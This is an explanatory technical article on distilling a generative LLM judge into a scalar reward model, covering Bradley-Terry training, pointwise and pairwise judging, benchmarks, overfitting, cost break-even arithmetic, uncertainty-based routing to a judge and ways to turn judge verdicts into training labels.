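# Distilling a Generative LLM Judge into a Reward Model: Methods, Overfitting and Reasoning Before Scoring

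## Generative judges, scalar reward models and what distillation means

A reward model is a program, nearly always a modified language model, that rates the answers of another language model. Developers use reward models in the later stages of training a chatbot, when there are far more answers to rate than people could read. One common design, the scalar reward model, has an output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. Another, the generative judge, keeps the ordinary output layer of a language model and writes an assessment ending in a verdict or a score. A scalar reward model needs only one pass through the network. A generative judge needs a pass for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, often hundreds of them, but its written assessment can catch errors that a quick score misses.

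Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. When the teacher is a generative judge and the student is a reward model, the aim is to keep as much of the judge's accuracy as possible in a model that needs little enough compute for large-scale training.

### Why training needs a reward signal

After pretraining, a language model has only learned to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model fills in George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and plant breeders' rights. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations, teaches it the format of an answer. This training is less effective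 at teaching why people prefer one acceptable answer to another, because nobody can write that preference down as a formula.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets at the preference through comparisons. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions. They then collect judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one" and fit a reward model to them. Finally the model under training, which the field calls the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights θ. The adjustment has roughly this shape:

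$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and the gradient is the direction in which the weights must move to make that answer more likely. The algorithm computes the number Ψ from the reward. The update makes the answer more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Written criticism must be converted into a number before it can be used in this formula.

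For some tasks, a simple program can compute the reward, for example by running unit tests on code or checking a sum against a known solution. No such program exists for a condolence letter or advice about a difficult landlord, so the reward has to come from a model that has learned to judge.

### One prompt, two answers

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. Answer A correctly explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, being both alive and dead until somebody looks. Answer B is the same sentence, but incorrectly says "entanglement" instead of "superposition".

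A scalar reward model reads the prompt together with answer A. The network produces an internal vector at the last token, and a small linear layer, the scalar head, turns that vector into a number. The model then scores B the same way. Liu and colleagues tried URM-LLaMa-3-8B, which gave A, the correct answer, 4.48 and B 4.47. A longer version of B, with the same error and an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. A policy trained on those scores would learn to make the mistake at greater length, and the developer could not tell why from the reward model's output.

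A generative judge receives instructions, the question and both answers. Lambert reprints a widely used set of instructions from MT-Bench, an evaluation of chatbots. Under these instructions, the judge must weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, disregard the order and length of the answers, write a short explanation, and finish with a code for A, B or a tie. On the cat question, a judge that knew the physics would write that both answers describe the same thought experiment, that entanglement concerns linked particles and is the wrong concept here, and that A is therefore better. A few lines of code then extract the verdict from the text. Because the model generates each token based on the ones before it, pointing out an answer's error in the explanation can influence the verdict, but a wrong explanation can also lead to a wrong verdict.

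That judge is hypothetical, but *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of both designs on a real example. In a school arithmetic problem, a man cancels a $60 cable package and buys Netflix for $10 and two other services at $10 each, with 20% off those two for buying them together. The proposed solution uses $10 as the full price of the pair instead of $10 each, so it gets a discounted price of $8 instead of $16 and a saving of $42 instead of $34. A scalar model trained to classify solutions as correct or incorrect scored this one 0.999 out of 1. A model trained to write out a check of each step found the mistake and scored the solution 0.0015.

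The second score also shows how a model that writes text can produce a number. After writing its check, the model is asked whether the solution is correct, and the score is the probability it assigns to the token "Yes". Zhang and colleagues sample 32 separate checks by default and average the probabilities. They chose the cable example to make a point, and the contrast is not always as large. On a harder algebra problem with an error in the solution, the scalar model gave 0.827 and the averaged checks gave 0.438, which is below one half and so low enough to reject the solution, but not confidently.

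### The Bradley-Terry model

People who compare answers supply choices, while a scalar model has to output numbers. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the two scores as follows, with y_w for the winning answer and y_l for the losing one:

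$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}} = \sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by e to the power r_w gives the second. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

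$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

If the cat scores are read as Bradley-Terry scores, the correct answer's lead of 0.01 over its one-word variant gives it a 0.5025 probability of being better. The loss for that pair is 0.688, compared with 0.693 for a coin toss. The correct answer trails the longer wrong answer by 0.18, so its probability of being better is 0.455 and the loss is 0.787. During training, the gradient of a pair's loss with respect to the score gap has magnitude 1 − σ(r_w − r_l). This is 0.545 for the pair in the wrong order and would be 0.007 for a pair that the model already separates by 5 points in the right order, so training is driven mostly by pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

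However, if the label records only that A won, the pull never quite reaches zero, because a wider gap always lowers the loss a little further. A soft label, which is a target probability such as 0.8, stops the pull at a finite gap (1.39 in that case).

Only the difference between scores enters the loss. Add any constant c to both of them and it cancels:

$$\sigma\big((r_w+c)-(r_l+c)\big)=\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

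A score of 4.48 therefore can't be called high or low on its own, because two reward models with the same preference probabilities can give the same answer 4.48 and −20. The constant can also differ between prompts, since the loss only compares answers to the same prompt. A 4 on a coding question need not mean the same as a 4 on a poem. The scores can still be used to choose the best of several answers to one prompt, because the constant doesn't change their ranking. A fixed cutoff, such as discarding every answer that scores below 2, is unjustified because the constant affects which answers fall below it. Multiplying the scores by a constant, unlike adding one, does change the probabilities. If the cat model's scores were multiplied by ten, its lead of 0.01 would become 0.1 and its confidence would rise from 0.5025 to 0.525.

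### Pointwise and pairwise judging

A pointwise model evaluates one answer at a time, and a pairwise model compares two. The scalar model above is pointwise and the MT-Bench judge is pairwise, but scalar models and generative judges can each take either form. A pairwise scalar model takes both answers as input and returns one number, whose sigmoid is the probability that the first answer is better. A pointwise judge writes about a single answer and then grades it. *CE-RM* (2026) describes a pointwise judge that first generates criteria from the prompt alone and then grades each answer from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, because whole points are too coarse.

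The choice between pointwise and pairwise forms may matter little for scalar models. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained both from the same 7-billion-parameter base model on commercial preference data. Accuracy was 69.4% for the pointwise form and 69.2% for the pairwise form on creative writing, 84.8% and 84.6% on mathematics, and 69.4% and 69.6% on code.

The choice between pointwise and pairwise judging matters more for generative judges. Many give a different verdict when the two answers swap places, so a careful user runs every comparison in both orders. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Scoring 16 answers to one prompt pointwise takes 16 judgements, but comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 in both orders. Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of pointwise scores can reproduce a cycle,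 so a pointwise scalar student trained on such verdicts can't match all of them.

### Three products of distillation

The simplest distilled model is a scalar student trained on the teacher's verdicts. The teacher compares many answer pairs, the developer keeps its choices and discards its explanations, and the student trains on those choices with the Bradley-Terry (BT) loss. A plain BT model, the usual baseline, has the same architecture and loss but learns from binary preference labels with no further supervision. Once trained, the student takes as much compute to run as any scalar model of its size. The teacher's reasoning affects the student only where it changed a verdict, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the teacher's mistakes from its correct choices.

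A student can also learn to reason and then give a verdict. It keeps its language-model output layer and trains on the teacher's whole text, the reasoning trace as well as the final choice, by ordinary next-token prediction. If the text consists of tokens t₁ to t_N, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(t_i \mid x, y_a, y_b, t_{<i})$$

so that every word of the explanation counts, and the verdict is one token among hundreds. Several teams add a filter and keep a trace only if it ends in the answer already known to be right. Reinforcement learning often follows, as in the recipe of Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*. The resulting student is itself a generative judge, usually smaller than its teacher, and it still has to write before it can decide. A judge of this type does not strictly need a teacher. Ye and colleagues had a model write its own judgements, sorted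 them into right and wrong by human labels, and trained the model to favour the right ones.

The remaining product is a student that reasons and then scores through a scalar head. It writes an assessment j of an answer, and the head reads the prompt, the answer and the assessment and returns a number r(x, y, j). Next-token prediction can train the student to write assessments, and the Bradley-Terry loss can train the head. The policy gets a finely graded score instead of a letter, but the student has to generate text for every answer. The score also depends on which assessment the student happens to write, so running it twice with random sampling can give two different scores for the same answer. The natural fix is to average the scores over several assessments, as in the cable-bill example.

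*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) uses "reward model distillation" in a different sense, to mean training a policy so that its probabilities reproduce a reward model's score differences. This transfers the reward model into the policy and produces no separate scorer.

### Two opposite meanings of "cold start"

Papers on reasoning judges use "cold start" to mean either starting reinforcement learning without a prior supervised stage or the supervised stage itself. Chen and colleagues use the first sense. Their "Cold Start RL" applies reinforcement learning directly to an instruction-following model, while their "Warm Start RL" follows training on a teacher's traces. *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (2025), about a model that grades search results, also uses the first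 sense. In that paper, reinforcement learning "from a cold start" produced unstable reasoning, and a supervised warm-up fixed this.

In *CE-RM*, by contrast, the "Cold Start" section describes supervised training on judgements from a larger model, Qwen3-Max. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) likewise has a "cold start phase" in which the model learns to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes both approaches among its "cold-start strategies", one that begins by imitating a teacher and one that begins directly with reinforcement learning, without a teacher.

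A likely source of the confusion is DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model whose training recipe many of these projects copied. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists "Cold Start" as the first of R1's four training stages. It explains that the stage uses thousands of worked examples to reduce instability in the early "cold start phase" of reinforcement learning, so the term refers to both the unstable phase and the stage meant to stabilize it.

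From here on, "warm start" means supervised training on a teacher's reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, and "RL from a cold start" means reinforcement learning without that training. Papers may use these terms differently, so checking whether a model was trained to imitate anything before reinforcement learning is more reliable than going by the label.

### The benchmarks

Most published comparisons of reward models and judges use a handful of test sets. Those below all measure whether the model ranks a better answer above a worse one.

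**RewardBench**, from *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four groups: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A model scores a point when it rates the chosen answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), uses mostly unpublished user prompts and generally sets one right answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

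**RM-Bench** has 1,327 prompts and tests whether a model can tell substance from style. Each correct and incorrect answer is written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In normal pairs both answers have the same style, in easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in hard pairs the incorrect answer does.

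**PPE Correctness** is one half of Preference Proxy Evaluations, which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*; the other half consists of 16,038 human votes. It uses 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following. Each prompt has 32 answers from a single model, all marked automatically. The accuracy score is how often a reward model picks the correct answer from a pair. Since both answers come from the same model, the errors are the sort that a policy would make in training.

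*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to difficult questions. In each pair, one answer is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong. A further 270 pairs come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). A judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its preferred answer changes.

That last rule affects comparisons between the two designs. A judge that guessed at random, independently for each order, would be right both times in 25% of cases, whereas a pointwise scalar model guessing at random would score 50%, because order doesn't affect its scores. The date of a score matters too. In 2024, the best RM-Bench average that Liu and colleagues highlighted for a small model was 70.1%, from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists 92.8% for that model's successor, which is the same size.

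### What counts as overfitting

A reward model overfits when it fits its training judgements well but ranks other answers poorly. In-distribution test data are new pairs from the same sources as the training data, and out-of-distribution data come from different sources. A student might agree with 95% of its training verdicts, 75% of new ones from the same collection and 55% of the labels in JudgeBench, so it would generalise poorly both to new pairs and to new sources. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that many reward models, especially scalar ones, still lose accuracy out of distribution, when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

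A model that favors long answers can look competent on one test and fail another. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, includes a deliberately crude baseline that judges answers by verbosity. It agreed with 59.8% of human votes on hard prompts, slightly more than the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which agreed with 59.3%. On the correctness pairs, the same baseline scored 46%, which is worse than guessing. A student that learned little from its teacher except a preference for long answers would show much the same pattern.

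Distillation adds a complication because the training labels are the teacher's judgments. If the student agrees with the teacher on new pairs and both are wrong, the student has reproduced the teacher's errors, which is different from overfitting. Distinguishing the two problems requires test pairs whose correct answers were established independently of the teacher. A low score on human preference data also doesn't prove much by itself. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on some older preference sets tops out between 60% and 70% because the human annotators disagree.

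## Deciding whether to distil: cost, speed and the quality of the judge

The usual reason to train a student reward model, rather than take rewards directly from the generative judge, is speed. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, call the judge's delay a bottleneck in policy training, and they estimate on their conference poster that a reasoning judge often writes more than 1,000 tokens per verdict. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives typical delays of 10 to 70 milliseconds for single-pass models and 0.5 to 5 seconds for models that generate text, which can also cost 40 to 400 times more per decision. Those ranges cover spam filters and search ranking as well as reward models, and they vary with hardware and input length.

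A student also gives finer scores. A judge that grades from 0 to 10 in half-point steps has only 21 grades, so when it scores eight decent answers, several will often tie, and training can't favour one tied answer over another. The student runs on the developer's own machines, so no outside provider can limit requests or retire the model during a training run. Adapting the student to a new domain takes one more batch of labels and a short round of training.

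In exchange, the developer loses the judge's written reasons, which may show why a policy has started earning high rewards for strange answers. Changing the criteria also becomes slower, because it requires new labels and retraining rather than a new line in the judge's prompt.

Accuracy on hard cases can suffer too. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, Xu and colleagues report 46.6% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model, which is worse than guessing. Qwen3-8B, a judge of about the same size, reached 74.4%, and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 reached 78.9%. But a scalar model can overtake a strong judge if its training data are good enough. The Skywork model's successor averages 92.8% on RM-Bench as a whole, according to *Skill-RM*, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 88.1% in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

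### A worked cost example

Suppose a policy-training run uses 100,000 prompts with 8 answers each, and the judge writes 982 tokens per judgement, a figure from a March 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues (not the RM-Bench paper). The 8 answers to each prompt form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. The last column of the table assumes 200 judgements a minute, the rate at which Xu and colleagues could query a remote copy of DeepSeek-R1.

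| Use of the judge | Judgements | Generated tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade every answer once | 800,000 | 786 million | 2.8 days |
| Compare all 28 pairs per prompt, in one order | 2,800,000 | 2.75 billion | 9.7 days |
| Label 100,000 training pairs, in both orders | 200,000 | 196 million | 17 hours |

Once the labelling is done, a scalar student generates no tokens. It still has to process the answers, but that is quick. Xu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter pairwise model scored the 11,943 pairs of RM-Bench in 518 seconds on four A100 GPUs. At that pace, 800,000 scores would take under ten hours.

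The timing of the work matters as well as the amount. A developer can have the judge label the reward model's training pairs in advance, but if the judge supplies rewards directly, every policy update has to wait for its grades. An update on 128 prompts needs 1,024 grades, which take about five minutes at 200 a minute.

The calculation counts only generated tokens, so it leaves out the compute needed to read prompts and answers and to train the student. It also assumes a single pass through the prompts and one sample per judgement. More careful judging would strengthen the case for distillation. Averaging 32 written checks per answer, as Zhang and colleagues do by default, would increase the tokens generated for grading from 786 million to 25 billion, and comparing every pair in both orders would take 5.5 billion.

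The break-even point does not depend on how much the judge writes. If N is the number of training pairs to label in both orders, M the number of judgements that the run would otherwise need, and L the tokens per judgement, distillation saves generated tokens when

$$M L > 2 N L, \quad \text{that is, when } M > 2N$$

With N = 100,000, distilling is cheaper only if the run needs more than 200,000 judgements. A run reaches that number at 25,000 prompts if the judge grades each of 8 answers, or at about 7,100 prompts if it compares every pair. Picking the best of 8 answers to each of 10,000 prompts takes 80,000 grades, so using the judge directly is cheaper.

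Distillation also stops saving tokens if the criteria keep changing, since four complete rounds of labelling use 786 million tokens, as much as grading every answer directly. It saves little if the judge writes very little. At 10 tokens per judgement, grading all 800,000 answers takes 8 million tokens, and reading the answers takes most of the compute for both judge and student. A developer who wants reasoning but can't afford DeepSeek-R1 could also use a small judge, since Qwen3-8B scored within five points of it on the hard pairs.

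Labelling fewer pairs lowers the break-even point, but the student may be worse. Xu and colleagues trained their pairwise model on only 6,766 human-labelled pairs, and it was right on 87.3% of RewardBench but only 68.0% of RM-Bench. A judge could label that many pairs in both orders using 13 million tokens. Grading directly with the judge would use more than that after about 1,700 prompts.

### Calling the judge only for uncertain pairs

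A system can also combine a scalar model with a judge. In Xu and colleagues' system, a pairwise model scores every pair, and DeepSeek-R1 judges only the pairs that the pairwise model is uncertain about. The pairwise model learned from human preferences, but a distilled student could replace it. The hybrid F/S-RM, which appears below among the held-out comparisons, combines a fast score and slower reasoning in one model.

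The authors chose a pairwise model because uncertainty is hard to define for a pointwise one. Uncertainty is commonly measured by training several models and comparing their outputs. But pointwise scores are fixed only up to a constant for each prompt, so two models can give a response different scores yet rank every pair of responses the same way. A pairwise model avoids this by directly predicting the difference between two responses' scores.

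A prediction can be uncertain because people disagree about the pair, or because the model has seen nothing like it in training. A stronger judge can help with unfamiliar pairs but can do little when people's tastes differ. Xu and colleagues therefore measure unfamiliarity, using a spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP), which needs only one model and one pass per input.

The network first turns the prompt and both answers into an internal vector h. A random matrix W and a random vector b, which stay fixed throughout training, convert h into a list of features φ. Learned weights β then combine the features into a raw preference score g:

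$$\phi(h) = c\,\cos(Wh + b), \qquad g = \phi(h)^\top \beta$$

Here c is a constant. After two passes through the training data, the authors freeze the network and make a third pass to record which features the training pairs produce. They sum these into a matrix, whose inverse Σ gives the uncertainty u:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i \sigma(p_i)\big(1-\sigma(p_i)\big)\,\phi_i \phi_i^\top, \qquad u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}, \qquad p = \frac{g}{u}$$

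The constants τ and λ set the scale, and I is the identity matrix. When many training pairs have features like those of the new pair, Σ is small in that direction and u stays close to 1. When few do, u is larger, and dividing the predicted difference p by u moves it towards zero, which means even odds. Spectral normalization limits how much the network's layers can stretch distances, which helps keep unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones in h.

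The system averages u over the two orders of the answers. If the average exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1's verdict replaces p. A win becomes a probability close to 1, a loss close to 0 and a tie one half. The inverse of the sigmoid then turns this probability back into a score difference. If a win is set at 0.99, every win counts as a difference of 4.6, however narrow the judged margin.

Xu and colleagues also sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge to check whether the uncertainty was useful. The table gives accuracy and total running time for both methods.

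| Test | Pairs sent to judge | Accuracy, by uncertainty | Accuracy, at random | Seconds, by uncertainty | Seconds, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 | 107 |
| | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 156 | 149 |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 | 208 |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 | 361 |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 | 541 |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 | 1,113 |
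| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 | 518 |
| | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 632 | 625 |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 | 1,093 |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 | 1,979 |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 | 2,615 |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 | 5,642 |

On RewardBench, sending a quarter of the pairs to the judge, DeepSeek-R1, closed two thirds of the gap between it and the cheap model. On RM-Bench, sending a similar share closed only 43% of the gap. Even after the judge had taken the 44% of RM-Bench pairs with the highest uncertainty, sending it the rest would have added another 6.2 points, so the cheap model made many mistakes on pairs with lower uncertainty. The poster reports correlations of only −0.21 and −0.23 between uncertainty and accuracy on the two tests.

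The advantage over random selection also shrinks when both methods are given equal time, because DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on uncertain pairs. In about 540 seconds on RewardBench, selection by uncertainty reached 90.6% and random selection 89.1%, a lead of 1.5 points compared with 2.4 points for an equal number of calls.

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts with four answers each. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 24.5% before training to 28.1% after training with the reward model alone. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to the judge raised it to 29.8%, while sending a similar number of randomly chosen pairs raised it to 28.5%. Most of the improvement came from the reward model. On MT-Bench, the best settings for random and uncertainty-based selection both scored 7.71 out of 10.

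Routing, unlike labelling, requires more tokens from the judge as the run gets longer. In the example with 100,000 prompts, the judge would generate about 500 million tokens if it received 18.3% of the 2.8 million pairs, more than twice as many as it would generate to label the training data. Routing and labelling use the same number of tokens when about 7% of pairs go to the judge. A developer can combine the two by saving the judge's verdicts and training the reward model on them, which Xu and colleagues suggest as a natural extension.

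### When the teacher is not worth copying

Cheap labels from a judge help only if the judge is better than the alternatives in the relevant subject. On the chat group of RewardBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.5% and the small model trained on human labels scored 95.8%, so copying the judge offered no gain there. On RM-Bench's safety questions, the judge led by less than a point, 92.0% to 91.2%. On mathematics it led 95.7% to 59.5%, but a program can often check mathematical answers without either model.

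Some tasks have no such check, and every available judge may do poorly on them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which a researcher reported strong confidence and gave scores at least two points apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. *TASTE* estimates human accuracy at 77%, based on researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

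With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance. It needed a lot of reasoning to do even that well. Baig and colleagues measured 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

A reader of *TASTE* pointed out on the forum LessWrong that the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models could not, which weakens the comparison between them. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. One of the authors accepted that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader thought both sides had too few resources, since the people had about ten minutes per proposal and the model had no web search. These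 objections weaken the claim that people have better research taste, but they give little reason to use the models as teachers, because a student would still learn from the same unreliable verdicts.

If a teacher's mistakes were random, more labels could make up for them. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/(2a − 1)², where a is the accuracy of the labels, so 60% accuracy requires about seven times as many pairs as 77% accuracy. But in *TASTE*, some of the mistakes were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Labelling in both orders can reduce this effect, but it can't remove a preference for the wrong qualities in a proposal.

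The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though the researchers' rubric, included in their instructions, said not to focus on this. The models' written justifications suggest that the question drove 42% of predictions when both proposals answered the same one, compared with 5% when they answered different ones. Hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 same-question pairs. That is a very small sample, but this kind of bias would matter most in policy training, which compares answers to the same prompt. Training the student on more labels from such a judge would only reinforce the bias.

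A developer can check for this before paying for labels. Measuring a teacher's accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 400 pairs with independently established answers. Having the teacher judge each pair in both orders would generate about 0.8 million tokens, at 0.4% of the labelling cost in the example.

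## Turning the judge's verdicts into training targets

Once a judge has passed such a check, the developer has to convert its verdicts into numerical targets for the student. A verdict on two answers can become a binary choice, a probability, a difference in score or a distribution over possible scores, and each needs its own loss. It is best to choose the target before labelling, because if the labelling script saves only which answer the judge preferred, the strength of that preference can't be recovered from the labels.

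### Choosing prompts and answers

The prompts should cover what users will ask, and even a very large random sample can underrepresent much of it. *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024), a method for training a chatbot with few human labels, used a base model to write 100 million prompts. Common requests, such as planning a three-day trip to Seattle, crowded out long and specialised ones. The team therefore sorted the prompts into a million clusters and took at most one prompt from each cluster in each round of training.

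The answers should come from the policy that the reward model will later score, or from a model much like it. Even then, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) explain in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the policy's answers drift away from those in the reward model's training data as the policy trains, and the reward model becomes "stale". Labelling fresh answers and retraining the reward model fixes this but takes time. Drawing answers from several versions of the policy should at least give the reward model a wider range to start with. Yasunaga and colleagues did this for policy training, taking 200 answers per prompt in equal shares from three checkpoints, because they found that using only the latest checkpoint could lead to overfitting.

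### Asking in both orders

The judge's token probabilities contain more information than the verdict it prints. Lee and colleagues prompt the judge to finish with "1" or "2", read off the probability of each token, and rescale the two so that they add up to 1. They then swap the answers, ask again and average the results. The label q for answer A is

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[P(\text{"1"} \mid A \text{ first}) + P(\text{"2"} \mid B \text{ first})\Big]$$

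Judging each pair in both orders matters most for small judges. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, the largest of three PaLM 2 models chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, the middle one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In those cases, the largest model chose the first position 94% of the time, while the other two nearly always chose the second. A developer therefore can't correct for position bias by reusing a fixed adjustment from another judge.

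The judge's probabilities from the two answer orders must be averaged before they are converted to a verdict. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The two verdicts contradict each other and cancel to a tie, but the average probability is 0.6, a slight preference for A. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two methods in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and counting a tie as half a point. Combining verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench and 57.5% on MT-Bench, while averaging probabilities first gave 73.1% and 78.1%. So the probabilities still held usable information for most of the contradictory pairs.

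### Sampling the judge several times

Token probabilities are less useful once a judge has written out its reasoning, because the winner is usually clear from the reasoning and the final token is nearly certain. Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o score single answers and measured the spread of its probabilities over the possible scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. To get a probability from a judge that reasons, the developer has to sample the whole assessment several times and count the verdicts.

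Suppose a judge assesses a pair ten times, five in each order, and prefers A in eight. The estimate is 0.8, but with only ten samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.94. Even ten out of ten leaves some uncertainty, so a common correction adds one imaginary win for each side, which turns 10/10 into 11/12, or 0.92.

Taking ten samples per pair, at 982 tokens each, would also bring the total for labelling 100,000 pairs to 982 million tokens, more than the 786 million needed to grade every answer directly in the earlier example. Asking the judge once in each order, and taking the other eight samples only if the verdicts disagree, would use fewer tokens. If they disagree on 18% of pairs, as with the largest PaLM 2 model, the total is about 338 million.

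Repeated sampling measures the judge's confidence, but it may not make the judge more accurate. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 sampled explanations per pair, agreement with human preferences was between 76.2% and 72.8%, depending on how much randomness they allowed, compared with 78.0% for a single explanation generated without randomness. Using four samples instead of 16 made almost no difference. They suspect that random sampling produces worse explanations. In one example, a sampled explanation praised a summary for including a diagnosis that only the other summary mentioned. Their judge, PaLM 2, dates from 2023, so the result may not hold for judges trained to reason.

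A more recent paper, *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), compares a majority vote over five verdicts with a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations. Both methods were given the same 256 human labels, and across six judges and four benchmarks, voting still performed worse than the probe. Neither voting nor collecting more of a judge's labels can remove its systematic errors.

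The difference can affect the trained policy. On LLMBar, a benchmark with misleading answer pairs, one judge's verdicts were right only 53% of the time. A small policy trained on those verdicts scored 46.3%, one trained on the probe's labels scored 78.7%, and one trained on the benchmark's own labels scored 82.5%. That test had only 80 items, and on RewardBench 2 the probe's advantage was 1.6 points. A probe also requires access to the judge's internals, which commercial providers rarely give.

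The pilot pairs are a good place to test whether the judge should explain its verdicts. For judges that assign scores, Wang, Zhang and Choi got better results without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons when they used the average score. But Prometheus-2-7B, a small judge, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench when it had to choose between two answers without explaining its choice. These judges were 2024 models that wrote brief explanations, not models trained to reason at length.

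### Discarding and down-weighting verdicts

Some pairs will still have inconsistent verdicts. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with human annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and their filter would also work for a judge's samples. Three to five people rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The team kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, ratings of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is dropped. They also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero. The first rule removed 10% of pairs and the second 22%.

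Filtering raised agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that rise is automatic because the filter removes disagreements, and higher agreement doesn't prove that the remaining labels are correct.

Filtering also removes pairs that are close in quality, which a reward model needs to handle because a policy's answers to one prompt are often similar in quality. With the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge, dropping every pair whose verdict changed with the order of the answers would discard more than half the data. An alternative is to keep each pair and multiply its loss by a weight such as |2q − 1|, where q is the label. This weight is 0.6 for a label of 0.8 and zero for an even split. Soft labels make such weights largely unnecessary because they already push the two scores apart less when the judge is uncertain.

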